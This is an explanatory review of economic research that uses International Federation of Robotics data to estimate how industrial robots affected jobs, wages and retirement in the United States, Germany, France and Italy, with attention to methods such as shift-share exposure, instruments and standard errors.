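# Industrial Robots and Jobs in Europe and Asia: Studies Using International Federation of Robotics Data

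## How do economists estimate what robots do to local jobs?

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine. The same mechanical arm can weld car bodies and later, with a different tool and program, stack boxes. The number of these robots in use in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, and economists wanted to know what happened to the workers who had done such tasks. For a long time they had no consistent counts of robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, now supplies these counts, and since the late 2010s researchers have used them to estimate how robots affect employment and wages in the United States, Germany, France, Italy, China, Japan and elsewhere.

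In theory, robots can either raise or lower employment. When they take over workers' tasks, demand for labor falls, which economists call the displacement effect. But robots also lower costs, and the savings can pay for other work that people do. A rise in employment in other local industries alongside robot adoption is called the reallocation effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, built a model in which the balance depends largely on how much cheaper a robot is than the worker it replaces. A robot that is only slightly cheaper displaces workers but generates almost no savings to spend elsewhere, so employment falls, while a much cheaper robot can raise employment. In the same model, investment in ordinary capital takes no tasks away from workers and always raises wages and employment.

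Most of the studies compare local labor markets, which are areas where most residents also work, or the counties or cities that researchers use instead. Comparing regions captures effects that comparing factories would miss, such as a shop closing after a plant lays off its workers, or an engineering firm opening to serve a plant that has grown.

### What the IFR counts

The IFR defines robots more narrowly than most people do. An industrial robot must be programmable in at least three axes, and equipment built to serve one particular machine generally does not qualify, according to the federation's handbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). The definition also excludes elevators, conveyor belts and weaving machines. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) therefore advise readers to treat the counts as a proxy for automation in general in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a survey of the database.

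Every year the IFR asks nearly all of the world's robot suppliers how many robots they installed, by country and customer industry. National robot associations fill in for companies that do not answer. The data cover about 90% of the world market but, with minor exceptions, are not broken down below the country level. Most of the method described below is needed because the IFR has no figures for regions such as Bavaria or Michigan.

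According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), 5 million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. China accounted for 59% of the robots installed that year. Its share of all robots in operation is smaller because it started later. China had 2,027,000 robots in 2024, a little over two fifths of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025).

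These stock figures are estimates. Outside Japan, whose robot association reports its own stock, the IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot is retired after exactly twelve years. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested a service life closer to fifteen years, while cheap recent models may last less than five. The IFR also counts each robot as one unit, whether it is small and simple or large and sophisticated, and whether it is a 1993 or a 2019 model. It leaves out robots that companies build for their own use.

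The industry data are also incomplete. Jurkat and colleagues calculated that in the average country, 45.2% of the robot stock between 1993 and 2019 was not assigned to a specific industry. In western and northern Europe the figure was 27.9%, and it has fallen sharply since 2005. Acemoglu and Restrepo spread the unclassified robots across industries in proportion to the classified ones, which is reasonable if suppliers omit the industry more or less at random. Only eight countries, all European, have industry figures for the whole period. The US industry breakdown starts in 2004, and until 2011 the US figures include Canada and Mexico. Japan's series has a break between 2000 and 2001. Since 2015 the IFR has withheld any figure based on fewer than four companies and moved those robots to a less specific category, so a small country may have robots in an industry where recent data show zero.

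### From national counts to regional exposure

To get from countries to regions, economists combine the IFR's national figures with local employment records. They calculate each region's robot exposure, the number of robots per 1,000 workers that the region is predicted to have gained, given its initial mix of industries:

Robot exposure of a region = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local employment at the start) × (the national rise in that industry's robots per 1,000 workers)

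In a hypothetical country, the car industry gains 100 robots per 1,000 workers and every other industry gains 1. A region with 30% of its jobs in cars has an exposure of 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 1 = 30.7, while one with 2% has an exposure of 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98. Economists then test whether employment grew more slowly in the first region than in the second, after allowing for other differences between them.

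This is a shift-share measure, which weights each industry's national change (the shift) by that industry's initial share of local employment (the share). The shares date from the start of the period or earlier because later shares would already reflect the effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also correct for growth. An industry that doubles its output will buy more robots even if no further tasks become automatable, so they subtract the robots that the industry would have added through growth alone. The correction makes little difference because there were so few robots in 1993.

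Exposure is a prediction that rests on a strong assumption. As Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, which applies the method to Germany, it treats robot adoption per worker in an industry as the same in every region. A highly automated car plant and a workshop that assembles sports cars by hand therefore count the same per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not check their predictions against regional robot counts because none existed, but they found that more exposed American regions had more robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots. This is some evidence that the method ranks regions about right, but much weaker evidence that it gets the size of the differences right.

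The car industry is a bigger worry, because estimates of what robots did can easily pick up whatever else happened to car towns. In the invented example, one industry accounts for nearly the whole gap between 30.7 and 2.98, and real data look similar. Carmakers had 38% of all industrial robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. In Germany, the branches of the car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. A handful of car towns raise the average so much that mean exposure across German counties (4.6) is higher than the exposure of a county three quarters of the way up the ranking (4.5).

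Researchers test whether car towns drive the result by removing them and estimating again. When Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped the most exposed 1% of American regions, including Detroit and Lansing, the estimated fall in the employment-to-population ratio (employed people as a share of the population, though studies define both differently) grew from 0.45 to 0.57 percentage points per unit of exposure. The margin of error more than doubled, so the increase itself means little, but the loss clearly did not depend on Detroit. This test covers only the United States, so every other country needs its own.

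### Why robots in other countries come into it

A simple comparison of regions can misstate how robots affect jobs. If American carmakers buy robots because their unions have pushed wages up, the higher wages might themselves reduce employment in car towns, and those job losses would look like the effect of robots. A local recession could mislead in the opposite direction. If a slump makes Detroit's factories lay people off and postpone buying robots, low adoption will coincide with job losses, and robots will look less harmful than they are.

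Economists therefore look for an instrumental variable, a source of variation in robot adoption that is unrelated to domestic demand. They use robot adoption in other countries, reasoning that if robots get better at welding, carmakers everywhere will buy more of them, regardless of what American unions do or how Detroit's economy is faring.

Acemoglu and Restrepo first computed each industry's average rise in robots per worker across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They chose these countries because all five were ahead of the United States in robotics, and left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might be a poor guide. They then applied the European averages to each American region's industry mix in 1970, well before the robots arrived, to estimate the exposure the region would have had if its industries had added robots as Europe's did. Finally, they kept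 only the part of American exposure that the European figure predicts and related it to changes in employment and wages. In much of their analysis, they skip this last step and relate American jobs directly to the European-based exposure, as in the Detroit test above.

This method works only under two conditions. First, European robot adoption must predict American adoption, and it does, since broadly the same industries took up robots on both continents. Second, European adoption must be related to American jobs only through robots, which nobody can prove. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that a common shock, such as Chinese competition, could have hit the same industries in all rich countries and driven them all to automate. The European figures would then be biased in the same way as the American ones.

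Their checks are fairly convincing on the rival explanations they could measure. Within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to have smaller increases in Chinese imports (a correlation of −0.39). Regions with high exposure to robots after 1990 also showed no unusual trends in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. But neither check would detect an unmeasured worldwide shock that hit the robot-using industries only after 1990.

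### Error margins for regions that resemble each other

An estimate also needs a margin of error, and the usual method of computing one fails here because distant regions can depend on the same industry. When car sales fall, two car towns at opposite ends of a country both lose jobs, for reasons that may have nothing to do with robots. Conventional standard errors allow for links between neighboring regions but treat these two towns as independent evidence, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

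In 2019 the economists Adão, Kolesár and Morales proposed a remedy, which Dauth and colleagues adopted. Their shift-share standard errors allow the unexplained part of the results to be correlated across regions with similar industries, however far apart the regions are. The resulting margins of error are usually wider, sometimes much wider. Dauth and colleagues checked whether German counties with more manufacturing in 1994 went on to have higher robot exposure, as one would expect. The estimate was 0.66. Its conventional standard error was 0.08, which would make the relationship highly significant, but its shift-share standard error was 0.46, which makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. A result with only conventional standard errors therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if it narrowly clears the usual threshold for significance.

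### Jobs per robot, and the American estimates

Studies usually report their results as a coefficient: the change in the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points, for one more robot per 1,000 workers. To turn this into the number that newspapers quote, one calculates

Jobs per robot = (coefficient in percentage points / 100) × 1,000 / employment-to-population ratio

In a town of 1,000 people, 600 of whom work, the employment-to-population ratio is 0.6. One more robot per 1,000 workers means 0.6 of a robot in this town. If the coefficient is −0.2, the town loses jobs equal to 0.2% of its population, or 2 jobs. Dividing 2 by 0.6 gives about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. This division is easy to forget, and without it the answer would be 2.

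Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to 722 commuting zones, the local labor markets of the continental United States, for 1990 to 2007. They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure. They estimated that each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. The losses were heaviest in manufacturing and routine manual work, but they also reached construction, retail and personal services, where demand fell because local people had less to spend.

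The estimate of six jobs lost per robot is local, so multiplying it by the number of robots in the country would not give the national loss. It comes from comparing regions, which shows only how much worse the more exposed ones did than the others. Robots in Michigan also make cars cheaper in Oregon, and people across the country share in the profits, but the comparison misses these gains because they reach every region. To include them, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use their model of trade between regions, which lowers the estimated national loss to 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and the fall in wages to 0.42%. The national estimate is more relevant to policy but less certain, because it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

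Readers will also see slightly different American numbers from an earlier draft. In the working-paper version of *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio and 0.25% to 0.5% in wages. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment*, cite the draft's estimate of 6.2 jobs lost per robot, which corresponds to 0.37 points if the employment-to-population ratio is 0.6. The local estimate thus barely changed between draft and publication, but the published abstract gives a single figure, 0.2, near the bottom of the draft's range.

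### Comparing industries instead of regions

Graetz and Michaels were the first economists to use the IFR data. In *Robots at Work*, published in 2018, they compared industries, rather than regions, across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Industries that adopted more robots had faster growth in productivity and wages and lower output prices. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Their instruments for robot adoption were the share of an industry's hours in occupations that robots could replace and the share of its tasks that involve reaching and handling, both measured in the United States in 1980.

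Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran Graetz and Michaels's analysis with the original code and found that the results depended heavily on which industries were in the sample. Farming, mining, construction, utilities and education had hardly any robots. These industries gained an average of 0.084 robots per million hours worked, compared with 1.967 in manufacturing. Graetz and Michaels had also ranked industries by adoption and used the rank instead of the number of robots, which exaggerates small differences. In the ranking, moving from the 5th percentile to the 50th counts the same as moving from the 50th to the 95th, although the first is a difference of 0.087 robots per million hours and the second is a difference of 7.823.

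When Bekhtiar and colleagues limited the sample to manufacturing, their basic estimate of robots' effect on labor productivity fell from 0.663 to 0.024. The estimates for prices, wages and skills also shrank and lost significance. The reaching-and-handling instrument failed because, within manufacturing, industries with more of that work had adopted fewer robots. When they controlled for workers' age and sex, the productivity gain returned, but the wage effect turned negative.

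The revised abstract of *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, 2024) reports that using a sample of manufacturing and mining industries halves the effect on labor productivity, rather than eliminating it as they had found earlier. The price effects remain insignificant. The productivity gain is probably real but smaller, and the claims about prices are less certain.

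The regional studies face a similar criticism, because the regions with high exposure are manufacturing regions, and manufacturing employment was shrinking for many reasons besides robots. Economists usually respond by holding the initial share of manufacturing constant, so that a car town is compared with a textile town rather than a seaside resort. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, this barely changed the estimated loss per unit of exposure, which went from 0.41 to 0.43 points, so their result holds up, unlike the industry-level one.

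In their 2021 study, Bekhtiar and colleagues also found no significant effects of robots on productivity, prices or wages in any sample for the years 2008 to 2015. They lacked the data to test for changes in the workforce over that period. The American estimates stop in 2007. The IFR assumes that robots stay in service for twelve years, so practically none of the 5 million robots in its latest count were in service then.

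## What did robots do to jobs and workers in Germany?

The best-known German study, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), found that robots caused no overall loss of jobs. Counties with more exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services. According to *German Robots*, an early draft of the study from 2017, Germany had 7.6 industrial robots per 1,000 workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States. About a quarter of German workers had manufacturing jobs, compared with less than 9% of Americans. If each robot had eliminated as many jobs in Germany as in the American estimates, the losses would have been large and easy to find.

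The study compares 402 counties between 1994 and 2014. Its employment figures come from social security records, which cover private-sector employees but not civil servants or the self-employed. Because the records follow each person from job to job, the study can also identify which workers lost out and which adapted, which would be impossible with county totals alone. The robot data cover 25 industries, 20 of them in manufacturing, and the study uses robot adoption in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom as its instrument. Dauth and colleagues hold constant the makeup of each county's workforce, its initial mix of nine broad industry groups, and its exposure to both trade with China and Eastern Europe and investment in computers and communications equipment.

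### Did services make up for the losses in manufacturing?

The table shows Dauth and colleagues' estimates of how one more robot per 1,000 workers changed employment growth over the twenty years, in percentage points. The last column converts the estimates into numbers of jobs.

| Employment | Effect on growth | Conventional standard error | Shift-share standard error | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
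| Total | +0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.3 |
| Manufacturing | −0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 | −1.7 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 | +2.0 |

The growth effects in the two sectors cannot be added together because the sectors differ in size, but the job counts can. The counts come from separate estimates of robots' effects on the employment-to-population ratio. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the manufacturing part of that ratio by 0.048 percentage points, or about 1.7 manufacturing jobs per robot (0.048 / 100 × 1,000 / 0.28). The overall ratio, 0.28, is low because it counts only jobs covered by social security, as a share of the whole population.

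An estimate is usually significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. The manufacturing loss (2.9 times its error) and the gain elsewhere (2.2 times) are both significant with conventional errors, but neither is with the wider shift-share errors, which reduce both ratios to 1.6. The job counts are less certain still, because the gain of 2.0 jobs is not significant even with conventional errors.

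The abstract nevertheless states that new service jobs "fully offset" the manufacturing losses. That is the best single guess, but the evidence is also compatible with robots having had little effect on jobs in either sector. The evidence against a large overall loss is stronger. Even with the wider of the two standard errors for the total, the 95% range runs from about four jobs lost per robot to between four and five gained, which excludes the local US estimate of six lost.

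The estimates change little without the instrument. In their online appendix, Dauth and colleagues report ordinary regressions that give estimates of −0.44 for manufacturing, 0.70 for other sectors and 0.09 in total. Shocks specific to German industries therefore do not seem to drive the results, though a shock common to all of Europe would bias both sets of estimates.

In the 2017 draft, Dauth and colleagues estimated a loss of 2.12 manufacturing jobs per robot. They multiplied this by the 130,428 robots that Germany added between 1994 and 2014 to get a total loss of about 276,500 jobs, or 23% of the fall in manufacturing employment over the period. But the 2.12 figure is a local estimate, like the American estimate of six jobs per robot, and using it to calculate a national total is not really justified. The published version omits the calculation and uses the IFR's own 25 industries, whereas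 the draft spread the same data over 72.

### Were the exposed counties already different?

Dauth and colleagues checked whether the more exposed counties were already losing manufacturing jobs before the robots came. They related employment growth between 1984 and 1994 to later robot exposure, using only the 325 western counties because East German records do not go back that far. Manufacturing employment had, if anything, grown faster in the counties that later had more exposure (a coefficient of 0.35, with a shift-share standard error of 0.23), so the later loss did not continue an earlier decline.

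The check supports the services result less strongly, because employment outside manufacturing had also been growing somewhat faster in these counties (0.21, with an error of 0.12). Part of the later gain may therefore continue an earlier trend. When Dauth and colleagues hold the earlier growth constant, the western estimate for services falls from 0.68 to 0.54, while the one for manufacturing barely changes.

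The finding of no overall job loss describes the full twenty years better than the later part of them. If the analysis stops in 2007, as the American one does, the manufacturing loss shrinks to 0.13, with an error of 0.27, and the gain elsewhere is 0.40, with an error of 0.20. Most of the manufacturing loss thus appears only when the later years are included. In their 2017 draft, Dauth and colleagues split the period in two and found no notable job losses before 2004 but a significant loss of total employment between 2004 and 2014, even though robot exposure had risen more in the first decade. Later robots may have been worse for workers, or the recession of 2008 and 2009 may have hit the same industries.

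### Where did the new jobs come from?

Nearly all the growth outside manufacturing, 0.64 of the 0.72 points, was in business services, meaning companies that provide services such as information technology, cleaning and security to other companies. Consumer services such as restaurants and hairdressers accounted for 0.05 points. Dauth and colleagues conclude that the gains came from spending by local firms rather than households. In the United States, losses spread to shops and personal services as laid-off workers spent less. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, which would explain why losses did not spread this way there.

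Some of the gain in service jobs may reflect outsourcing. If a car plant replaces one of its own cleaners with a contractor's, the statistics show one fewer manufacturing job and one more service job, though the work is the same. This kind of outsourcing was growing in Germany, and Dauth and colleagues say automation could conceivably have sped it up. They do not estimate how many of the new service jobs are factory jobs that moved to contractors.

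The gain also depends on car making. When Dauth and colleagues separate robots in car making from all other robots, both are associated with similar losses in manufacturing (−0.44 and −0.47), but the gain outside manufacturing is 0.71 for car robots and only 0.07 for the others. The most exposed places are Wolfsburg (Volkswagen), Dingolfing-Landau (a large BMW plant) and Ingolstadt (Audi). Dauth and colleagues suggest that productivity gains were especially large in car making, and that they mattered more because Germany exports so many cars. A successful exporter that automates can sell more and buy more services from nearby firms.

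This makes the German result harder to generalize. There is little reason to expect the same growth in services in a region whose robots make plastics or household appliances, or in a country whose carmakers were losing customers. But the estimates for other robots are very imprecise, so they do not establish a net loss in those industries either.

### Who had to adjust?

Few factory workers actually moved into services because of robots. Most of the change came from young people who started their careers there instead of in a factory. Dauth and colleagues show this by splitting the manufacturing loss of 0.47 points according to where the workers of 2014 had been in 1994:

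| Manufacturing workers in 2014 | Contribution | Shift-share standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant as in 1994 | +0.17 | 0.08 |
| At a different manufacturing plant in 1994 | −0.25 | 0.12 |
| Entered the labor market after 1994 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| In another sector, in another region or out of work in 1994 | −0.14 | not reported for the group |

Incumbent workers in exposed counties were more likely to still be at their original plant twenty years later, a result that is significant even with the wider standard errors. Those who left were less likely to find work at another local manufacturer. Together these two effects account for only 0.08 points of the loss. The remaining four fifths or so came from people, mostly young, who never joined a local factory. Young people showed the opposite pattern in services, where new entrants to the labor market added 0.57 points to employment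 growth, though with a standard error of 0.35.

A German plant has reason to keep workers whose tasks a robot has taken over, because dismissals are expensive and a plant that becomes more productive has other work to offer. Three quarters of the extra employment at the original plant was in occupations different from those the workers held in 1994. The new occupations tended to be better paid, with less routine work and more college graduates, although these differences are not statistically significant with shift-share standard errors.

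For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or younger with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09. In a county with the average exposure of 4.6, the share with a degree therefore rose by about half a percentage point. Both results remain statistically significant with shift-share standard errors. It is hard to say whether young people lost out overall, because they had less access to factory jobs, but more of them obtained degrees and the jobs they took involved less routine work.

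### What happened to earnings?

Average wages in a county are a poor guide to what robots did to pay. If a plant stops hiring low-paid beginners, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Dauth and colleagues therefore followed 720,562 people for twenty years. In 1994, all of them were aged 22 to 44, worked in manufacturing and had been in their job for at least two years. A person's exposure is the number of robots added per 1,000 workers in their original industry. The comparison below is between a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure (26.1 robots) and one at the 25th (5.5).

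Over the twenty years, the more exposed worker earned about 3,357 euros less in total, or 8.7% of one year's starting pay, a small difference that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences by type of employer were larger. Earnings at the original plant were higher by about 43% of a year's pay, while earnings at other manufacturers were lower by about 37% and earnings in services by about 15%. The shortfall at other employers was mostly in the worker's old occupation, so a welder who left had trouble finding another welding job.

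Dauth and colleagues interpret these figures as gains for workers who stayed and losses for those who had to leave. The figures do not show this directly, because they split earnings by where people earned them and do not compare the pay of stayers and leavers. The more exposed worker also spent 171 more days at the original plant. At the sample's average daily earnings, those extra days would bring in about 56% of a year's starting pay, more than the observed gain of 43%. Longer stays can therefore explain the whole gain, and there is no sign here that stayers earned more per day.

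The effects also varied by occupation. Machine operators, whose tasks robots take over most directly, lost about 41% of a year's starting pay in the same comparison. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists seem to have gained slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant.

In a 2017 draft, Dauth and colleagues reported that robots significantly reduced the average earnings of incumbent workers, and suggested that workers or their unions had accepted lower wages in return for job security. In the published version, the estimate is about half as large and its standard error is nearly four times as large. The standard error grew partly because the draft treated the same industry in different federal states as separate evidence. The published version does not, since the robot data vary only between industries. Some workers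 may still have accepted lower wages for job security, but the average loss that suggested this is no longer statistically significant.

### Did unions protect workers?

If dismissal costs explain why plants kept their workers, the effect on retention should be stronger where unions are stronger. Dauth and colleagues used a 1993 household survey to split counties by whether union membership in their region was above or below the median. Manufacturing employment fell by 0.26 points per unit of exposure in the high-membership group and by 0.75 in the low-membership group. The effect on workers staying at their original plant was twice as large where membership was high (0.26 against 0.13).

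Dauth and colleagues warn that unions may not have caused the difference, because the two groups of counties may differ in other ways, such as local preferences. The half-point gap between the groups could also easily be chance, since the shift-share errors are 0.28 and 0.54.

Better evidence comes from individual plants. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. A council can veto dismissals unless a labor court overrules it. Using a survey of plants rather than IFR data, they compared workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a council. Robots made blue-collar workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at their plant, but only in plants with a council. Where replacements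 were hard to find, plants kept their workers with or without a council.

Councils also seem to have prevented wage cuts of about 3.5% for older workers and those in routine manual jobs. They did not stop plants from adopting robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, trained more of their staff when the robots arrived and had faster productivity growth afterward. Large plants are much more likely to have a council, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of plant rather than the council. Still, Findeisen and colleagues compare workers before and after a known robot installation, which makes their evidence on worker protection considerably stronger than the comparison of counties.

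### Training and early retirement

Robots may lead older workers to retire early even if their employers don't fire them. In *Training or Retiring?*, Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect using the same counties, period and measure of robot exposure. The study counted people as early retirees if they permanently left the employment records at 50 or older but before the official retirement age, and had neither died nor emigrated.

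Robots increased early retirement among manufacturing workers. The share of early retirees was 0.41 percentage points higher in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th, compared with an average share of 16.4%. Most of these workers retired directly, without first drawing unemployment benefits. The effect is modest, but it suggests that plants did not find new tasks for everyone and that public pensions covered part of the cost. Bertermann and colleagues acknowledge that some of their robot results lose significance with shift-share standard errors, but they do not specify which.

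Their finding on training is weaker. They report that robot exposure raised participation in formal courses, mainly in professional services such as consulting and research, and had no significant effect in manufacturing. But they did not measure training in each county. They averaged industry training rates, weighted by each industry's initial share of local jobs, so two counties that start with the same industries get the same score no matter what their workers do later. The result shows that exposed counties had more jobs in industries that train a lot, not that robots led anyone to take a course. Even if the estimate is correct, the effect is tiny. The difference between the two counties compared earlier is 0.04 percentage points, when nearly 12% of workers take a course each year.

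Neither study follows individual workers who were over 45 in 1994. These workers were the closest to retirement when German industry was adding robots fastest, so more people may have left work early because of robots than the studies show.

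## Do France, Italy and Europe as a whole show the same pattern?

In Italy, much as in Germany, total employment did not clearly fall, and workers who already had factory jobs stayed in them longer. In France, by contrast, the standard method gives an even larger job loss per robot than in the United States. Studies of individual French companies disagree about whether automation reduces employment at all, partly because they define automation differently.

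### How many jobs did robots cost in France?

In their 2019 article, Aghion and colleagues also applied the American method to France. They compared 297 employment zones, the French equivalent of commuting zones, using census employment data for 1990 to 2014 and robot counts for 1994 to 2014. France added only about 20,000 robots in that time. Exposure averaged 1.16 robots per 1,000 workers, a quarter of the German average, and varied much less from place to place. Their instrument for exposure was robot adoption in Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and four Nordic countries, applied to each zone's 1978 industry mix.

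One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a French zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.69 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.24. The estimate controls for trade with China and Eastern Europe, investment in computers, and differences in region, industry, age and education. An ordinary regression with the same controls but without the instrument gives a loss of only 0.40 points, which is not statistically significant. The estimates may differ because French companies bought robots when business was good, which would hide some of the job losses. Still, the French result depends on the instrument, whereas the German results hardly change without it.

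Aghion and colleagues converted the estimate into jobs with the usual formula, taking 0.64 as the national employment-to-population ratio:

(0.686 / 100) × 1,000 / 0.64 = 10.7 jobs lost per robot

They then multiplied 10.7 by 20,000 robots to get a national loss of 214,000 jobs. This step has the same flaw as the calculation in the German draft. If the gains that all regions share reduced the French figure by the same proportion as the American one, it would be about 120,000, but that proportion may not hold in France.

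Even without that problem, the total is very uncertain. The 95% range, calculated with conventional standard errors, runs from 3.3 to 18.1 jobs per robot, or from about 67,000 to 362,000 jobs nationally. The French estimate would lose significance at the 5% level if shift-share standard errors were more than about 45% larger than the conventional ones. In Germany they were about 30% larger for total employment and 80% larger for manufacturing, so the French estimate might or might not remain significant.

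The timing of the French losses is also hard to explain. The number of robots in France stopped growing in 2007 and fell slightly after 2012, yet extending the analysis from 2007 to 2014 raises the estimated loss from 0.44 to 0.69 points. Robots that arrived earlier may have taken years to affect employment. But the recession may also have hit the industries that use robots, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that French carmakers were moving production elsewhere, which would look like an effect of robots. When they dropped the two most exposed zones, Poissy and Belfort-Montbéliard-Héricourt, the estimated loss grew to 0.99 points (standard error 0.35), so those two zones do not explain the result, though car plant closures elsewhere still could. The French study does not report separate estimates for robots in the car industry and robots in other industries, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did.

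Among people aged 25 to 54, employment fell most for those without even a basic vocational certificate and less for those with one. The effect was not significant for people with a high-school diploma or for college graduates, though the estimate for college graduates was positive.

Aghion and colleagues estimated only the effect on total employment, so their results don't show whether French factories lost more jobs per robot than German ones, or lost about as many but without enough new service jobs to offset the losses.

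### Why do other French studies disagree?

The same three economists, joined by Xavier Jaravel, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion with different data. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (2023), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues used data on French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017 to study investment in modern manufacturing capital, a broad category of equipment that includes automation technologies. As an instrument, they used changes in the productivity of foreign equipment makers, because these changes matter more to French companies that were already buying from those makers.

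Investment raised employment in plants, companies and industries, even among unskilled industrial workers. It also raised sales, exports and profits and lowered consumer prices. In a companion article, *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), the same four economists found that commuting zones with more of this investment gained jobs and had higher wages.

Their explanation is that a company that modernizes can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. If the rivals are abroad, the jobs come to France, but if the rivals are also French, one company's gain may be another's loss. In line with this, Aghion and colleagues found that industries as a whole gained jobs only if they were exposed to import competition.

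Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, looked for those losses directly. They used a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These were 1% of the 55,390 companies in the sample but employed 20% of the workers. Hours worked grew about 10.9% more at adopters than at similar companies in the same industry. Value added, which is the value of a company's output minus the cost of the materials it buys, grew about 20% more, so a smaller share of it went to workers.

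Employment at a competing company fell by 2.5% (standard error 1.1) when adopters' share of its markets was 10 percentage points higher. For an industry with average adoption (20%), Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that growth at adopters raised employment by 0.7% and losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%. They cite similar losses among competitors in Spain.

The net figure is less certain than the finding that adopters grow. It leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries. The study also has no instrumental variable for robot adoption. Companies with good prospects may be more likely to buy robots, in which case some of their growth would have happened anyway.

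Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* that a simple comparison of companies that import robots with those that don't would misattribute earlier growth to the robots. Customs records from 1994 to 2013 show 859 manufacturers importing robots. These companies had grown faster than others for five years before their first import, and afterward their advantage in employment growth gradually disappeared.

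Their model shows when automation should add jobs at a company and when it should cut them. If machines do a share κ of the company's tasks, automating slightly more of them changes employment, in proportional terms, at the rate

(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − κ)

Here w/r is the cost of a worker relative to a machine, and σ is the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. The first term is the extra work from lower prices and higher sales, and the second is the displacement effect. Suppose a worker costs twice as much as a machine and machines already do 20% of the tasks. With σ = 4, the rate is 3 × 0.69 − 1.25 = 0.83, so automating another 1% of tasks raises employment by about 0.8%. With σ = 2, the same change lowers employment by about 0.6%. Companies that compete with imports usually face a high σ, which fits the finding that investment raised employment only in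 industries exposed to imports.

To separate the effect of robots from that of business going well, Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculated how exposed to robots each company was before the period began. They multiplied the share of its workers in jobs that robots can do, such as welding, by the importance of imported robots at other companies in its industry. More exposed companies lost jobs, while their value added per worker rose. The average maker of car parts, for example, would see employment fall by 0.3 percentage points a year relative to the average winemaker.

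They believe that Aghion, Jaravel and their co-authors found gains because they used a broad measure of capital, which includes general equipment that helps workers as well as robots that replace them. When they added other machines for lifting, loading and welding to their own measure, the estimated job loss shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but does not fully account for the disagreement, because the estimate did not turn positive.

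Their own result has a weakness too. The estimated job loss is the same when they leave out every company that imported robots, which leaves about 98% of the sample. Some of the remaining companies may have bought robots from French suppliers, and others may have lost business to competitors with robots. But the exposure measure may also reflect something else that hurt companies with many manual workers.

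The French studies compare as follows:

| Study | Measure of automation | Comparison | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues (2019) | IFR robots, assigned to zones by industry | Employment zones, 1990–2014 | 10.7 jobs lost per robot |
| Aghion and colleagues (2023) | Modern manufacturing capital | Plants, companies and industries, 1995–2017 | Gains, but for whole industries only where they compete with imports |
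| Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) | Known purchases of robots | Manufacturers, 2010–2015 | Adopters grow, competitors shrink, industry employment falls 3.2% |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2023) | Exposure based on robot imports and workers' occupations | Manufacturers, 1996–2013 | More exposed companies lose jobs |

Unlike IFR data, company data show which firms bought robots, but they miss the effects on other local employers, and customs records omit robots made in France. The data used by Bonfiglioli and colleagues also lack the two biggest French carmakers, because the statistics office reports only consolidated accounts for such groups. Yet differences in robot exposure between employment zones come mainly from car making. The regional and company studies therefore partly cover different employers, so a result from one kind of study is not enough on its own to refute a result from the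 other.

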